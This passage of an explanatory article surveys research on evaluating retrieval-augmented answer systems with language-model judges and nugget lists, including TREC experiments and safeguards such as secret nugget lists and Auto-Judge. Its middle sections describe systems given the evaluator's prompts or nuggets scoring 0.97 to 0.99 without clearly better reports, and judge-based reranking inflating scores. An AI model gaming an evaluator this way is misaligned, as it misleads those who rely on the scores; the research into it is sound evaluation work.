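The same paper tests whether better selection improves the finished answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote answers from three sets of ten documents, and Llama 3.3 70B matched the answers to the nuggets. The last column uses the benchmark's labels for which nuggets each document contains. A real system would not have these labels.

| | Coverage-trained retriever | With selection step | Selection with the benchmark's labels |
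| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuggets in the documents | 0.791 | 0.799 | 0.888 |
| Nuggets in the answer | 0.239 | 0.266 | 0.247 |
| Strict vital score | 0.350 | 0.351 | 0.322 |
| Factual sentences that citations support | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.642 |

Near-ideal selection gave the model noticeably more nuggets, but the answers did not include more of them. In the lower three rows, the differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The selection step slightly reduced the share of nuggets in the answer on the DUC-2004 requests, and its effect over both collections was almost zero.

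Ideal passages raised answer coverage in the 2025 CRUX experiments, but the evidence improved much more there, so the two results need not conflict. A small gain in retrieval may not noticeably raise answer coverage when the model uses only about a third of the evidence it has.

Getting the model to use more of its documents worked better. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, the model reviewed its first answer, named documents it had underused and rewrote it. Two such rounds raised the strict vital score from 0.338 to 0.424 with the same ten documents, and a third did not raise it further. The rewritten answers had a target of 18 sentences instead of 12, but asking for 18 sentences at the start did not increase coverage, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. The share of supported sentences fell from 0.703 to 0.661, which could be due to chance.

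In another experiment in the paper, the model received the text of the nuggets it had missed. Its answers included 77% of the nuggets available in the documents, up from 33%, but the share of supported sentences dropped to 41.3% because the model repeated the supplied facts without being able to cite a source for them. These answers would have ranked far above the rest on coverage alone.

Developers can also use coverage as a reward when training the model that writes the answers. Coverage alone doesn't discourage padding or false statements, so developers would probably want to penalise those separately, and would need to check the length and accuracy of answers to questions outside the training set.

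### When the system has the evaluator's list

A list of nuggets samples what a good answer should contain, much as an exam samples a course. It works as a test because the system answers without access to the list. A system given the six facets in the invented vegetable example could get full marks by writing one sentence on each. Adding anything else, such as how long frozen vegetables keep, would not raise its score.

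*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system gains from such knowledge. It compared the ordinary Crucible system with versions that had access to the judge's prompts, the assessors' nuggets, or both. The tests used the same 19 NeuCLIR requests, for which assessors had written the nuggets without help from a language model.

Access to the prompts raised citation support by 18% to 20% but did not generally raise nugget recall. Access to the nuggets raised recall by 44% to 59%. With access to both, the system scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures, including the share of relevant sentences and the number of nuggets per sentence.

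Dietz and colleagues do not regard these scores as real achievements. They compared two reports on one request, one from the ordinary system and one from the version with both kinds of access, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. The ordinary report had a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements, while one team member found the other report's citations more trustworthy. A single pair judged by the people who built the system is weak evidence about average quality. But if the near-perfect score had reflected a near-perfect report, the choice would probably have been easier.

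No competitor should have the full list, so the experiment shows an upper limit. But a system's own list can partly overlap with the official one without any leak. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible's list happened to include one of the assessors' questions, on how much a court had ordered the manufacturer to pay. The overlap is probably larger when a language model writes the first draft of the official list, as it did for many queries in the RAG track.

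Results from TREC 2025 suggest that the problem also affects ordinary competitions. In the RAGTIME track, Auto-ARGUE gave versions of Crucible that used its citation check between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, scores for the team's different methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks used different questions and slightly different measures, but the automatic scores were so close to the maximum that they could barely be used to tell which method was better.

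### Real improvements and unreliable rankings

A judge can stop being useful even if nobody sees the nuggets. Clarke and Dietz simulated this for retrieved passages using UMBRELA, the tool that labelled passages for relevance in the 2024 RAG track. They reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's labels, then ranked the systems twice, once with those labels and once with human ones.

Among the 60 best systems, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.63, compared with 0.84 before the reordering. Among the top five it was -0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders. Small score changes can reorder five systems with similar scores, so the negative value should be interpreted cautiously. The score inflation is clearer, as twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

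The same experiment provides the best argument for such methods, because the reordering consistently improved the results under human labels. In the actual competition, reordering the track's baseline with a similar language-model judge moved it from ninth place to fourth under human assessment. A developer who avoided the technique to protect the evaluation would give users worse results.

These findings are compatible, because a component can improve every system while making it harder to tell which system is best. Dietz argues that comparing a language-model judge's ratings with people's validates the judge only for systems like those in the test. If none of those systems used such a judge internally, the test gives little evidence of how well the judge rates newer ones that do. Clarke and Dietz expect judges' agreement with people to decline further as developers build evaluation tools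 into their systems.

Using the same model to write and judge answers is not always so harmful. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested this with RAG answers written from passages that contained a planted error. Three models judged the answers against the original passages, without knowing which model had written each answer. The paper found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss such errors in answers from their own model. When an answer had avoided the planted error, the model that had written it reported a mistake 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two did. This could mean leniency or fewer false alarms.

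Language-model judges also have trouble with close comparisons for reasons unrelated to shared parts. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that the judges' correlation with people was "concerningly low" when the models being compared performed similarly. Developers usually make this kind of comparison, between last week's version and this week's.

### Keeping the test independent

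The simplest safeguard is to keep the nuggets secret until the competition ends. This prevents direct copying, but systems can still guess many of the nuggets. At Rag4Reports, Crucible covered 44.7% of the assessors' nuggets when it worked from a list that a model had written from memory, and 42.5% when the list came from comparing other systems' reports. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* therefore recommends human-built lists that a language model cannot regenerate from the query alone. Facts that are recent, obscure or specific to a few documents should be harder to guess, but evaluators would have to avoid filling the list with trivia.

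Using several judges is another common proposal. Łajewska and Balog scored GINGER with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave its best version 0.500, 0.543 and 0.659. The three put the GINGER versions in the same order, which is reassuring unless they share a bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that asking a judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. For m judgments, each typically off by e and with a correlation of c between their errors,

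typical error of the average = e × √(c + (1 - c) / m)

If e is 0.15, averaging three judgments reduces the error to 0.087 when their errors are independent, but only to 0.140 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Combining judges that check different things may help more. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues compared several student-built judges. One wrote a five-item checklist for each request. Its ranking had a tau of 0.669 with the official ranking by nugget coverage, but -0.048 with the one by citation support. A judge that only checked citations agreed more with the citation ranking (0.527) than with the coverage ranking (0.245). The students used different models and prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what each judge checked. An attempt to combine content and citations did well on both measures in development (0.669 and 0.482), but fell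 behind the citation judge in the final test.

Since 2025, a TREC project called Auto-Judge has tested automatic judges. According to Farzi and colleagues, it collects answers from other TREC tracks, removes team names and runs the judges on the answers before the human assessments are available. The organisers delay publishing the official rankings, and participants get their results through an online service. This makes it less likely that a language model has seen the right answers in training.

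The pilot used three tracks from 2025. In DRAGUN, systems write reports that help readers assess whether a news article is trustworthy. The table shows how well two open models, each grading answers directly, reproduced the official rankings. The last column is a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

| Track and official score | Tau | Top-weighted tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
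| RAG, strict vital score | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| RAGTIME, nugget coverage | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.44 to 0.47 |
| DRAGUN, support score | 0.40 to 0.43 | 0.34 to 0.36 |

Agreement was lower near the top of the rankings on every track, as Clarke and Dietz had found for passages. On DRAGUN, a formula based on shared words and length reached an ordinary tau of 0.53, higher than either language model. The RAGTIME values again measure agreement with Auto-ARGUE rather than with people.

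These were simple baseline judges, and better ones may do well. But even a judge that passes will need to be retested against new human assessments whenever systems change. Dietz and Yang submitted a fully automatic judge to Rag4Reports, but they recommend that organisers keep human oversight and never rely on a single automatic list of nuggets. For its 2026 round, TREC Auto-Judge accepted judges until October 14 and planned to compare them with human assessments after that year's TREC conference.
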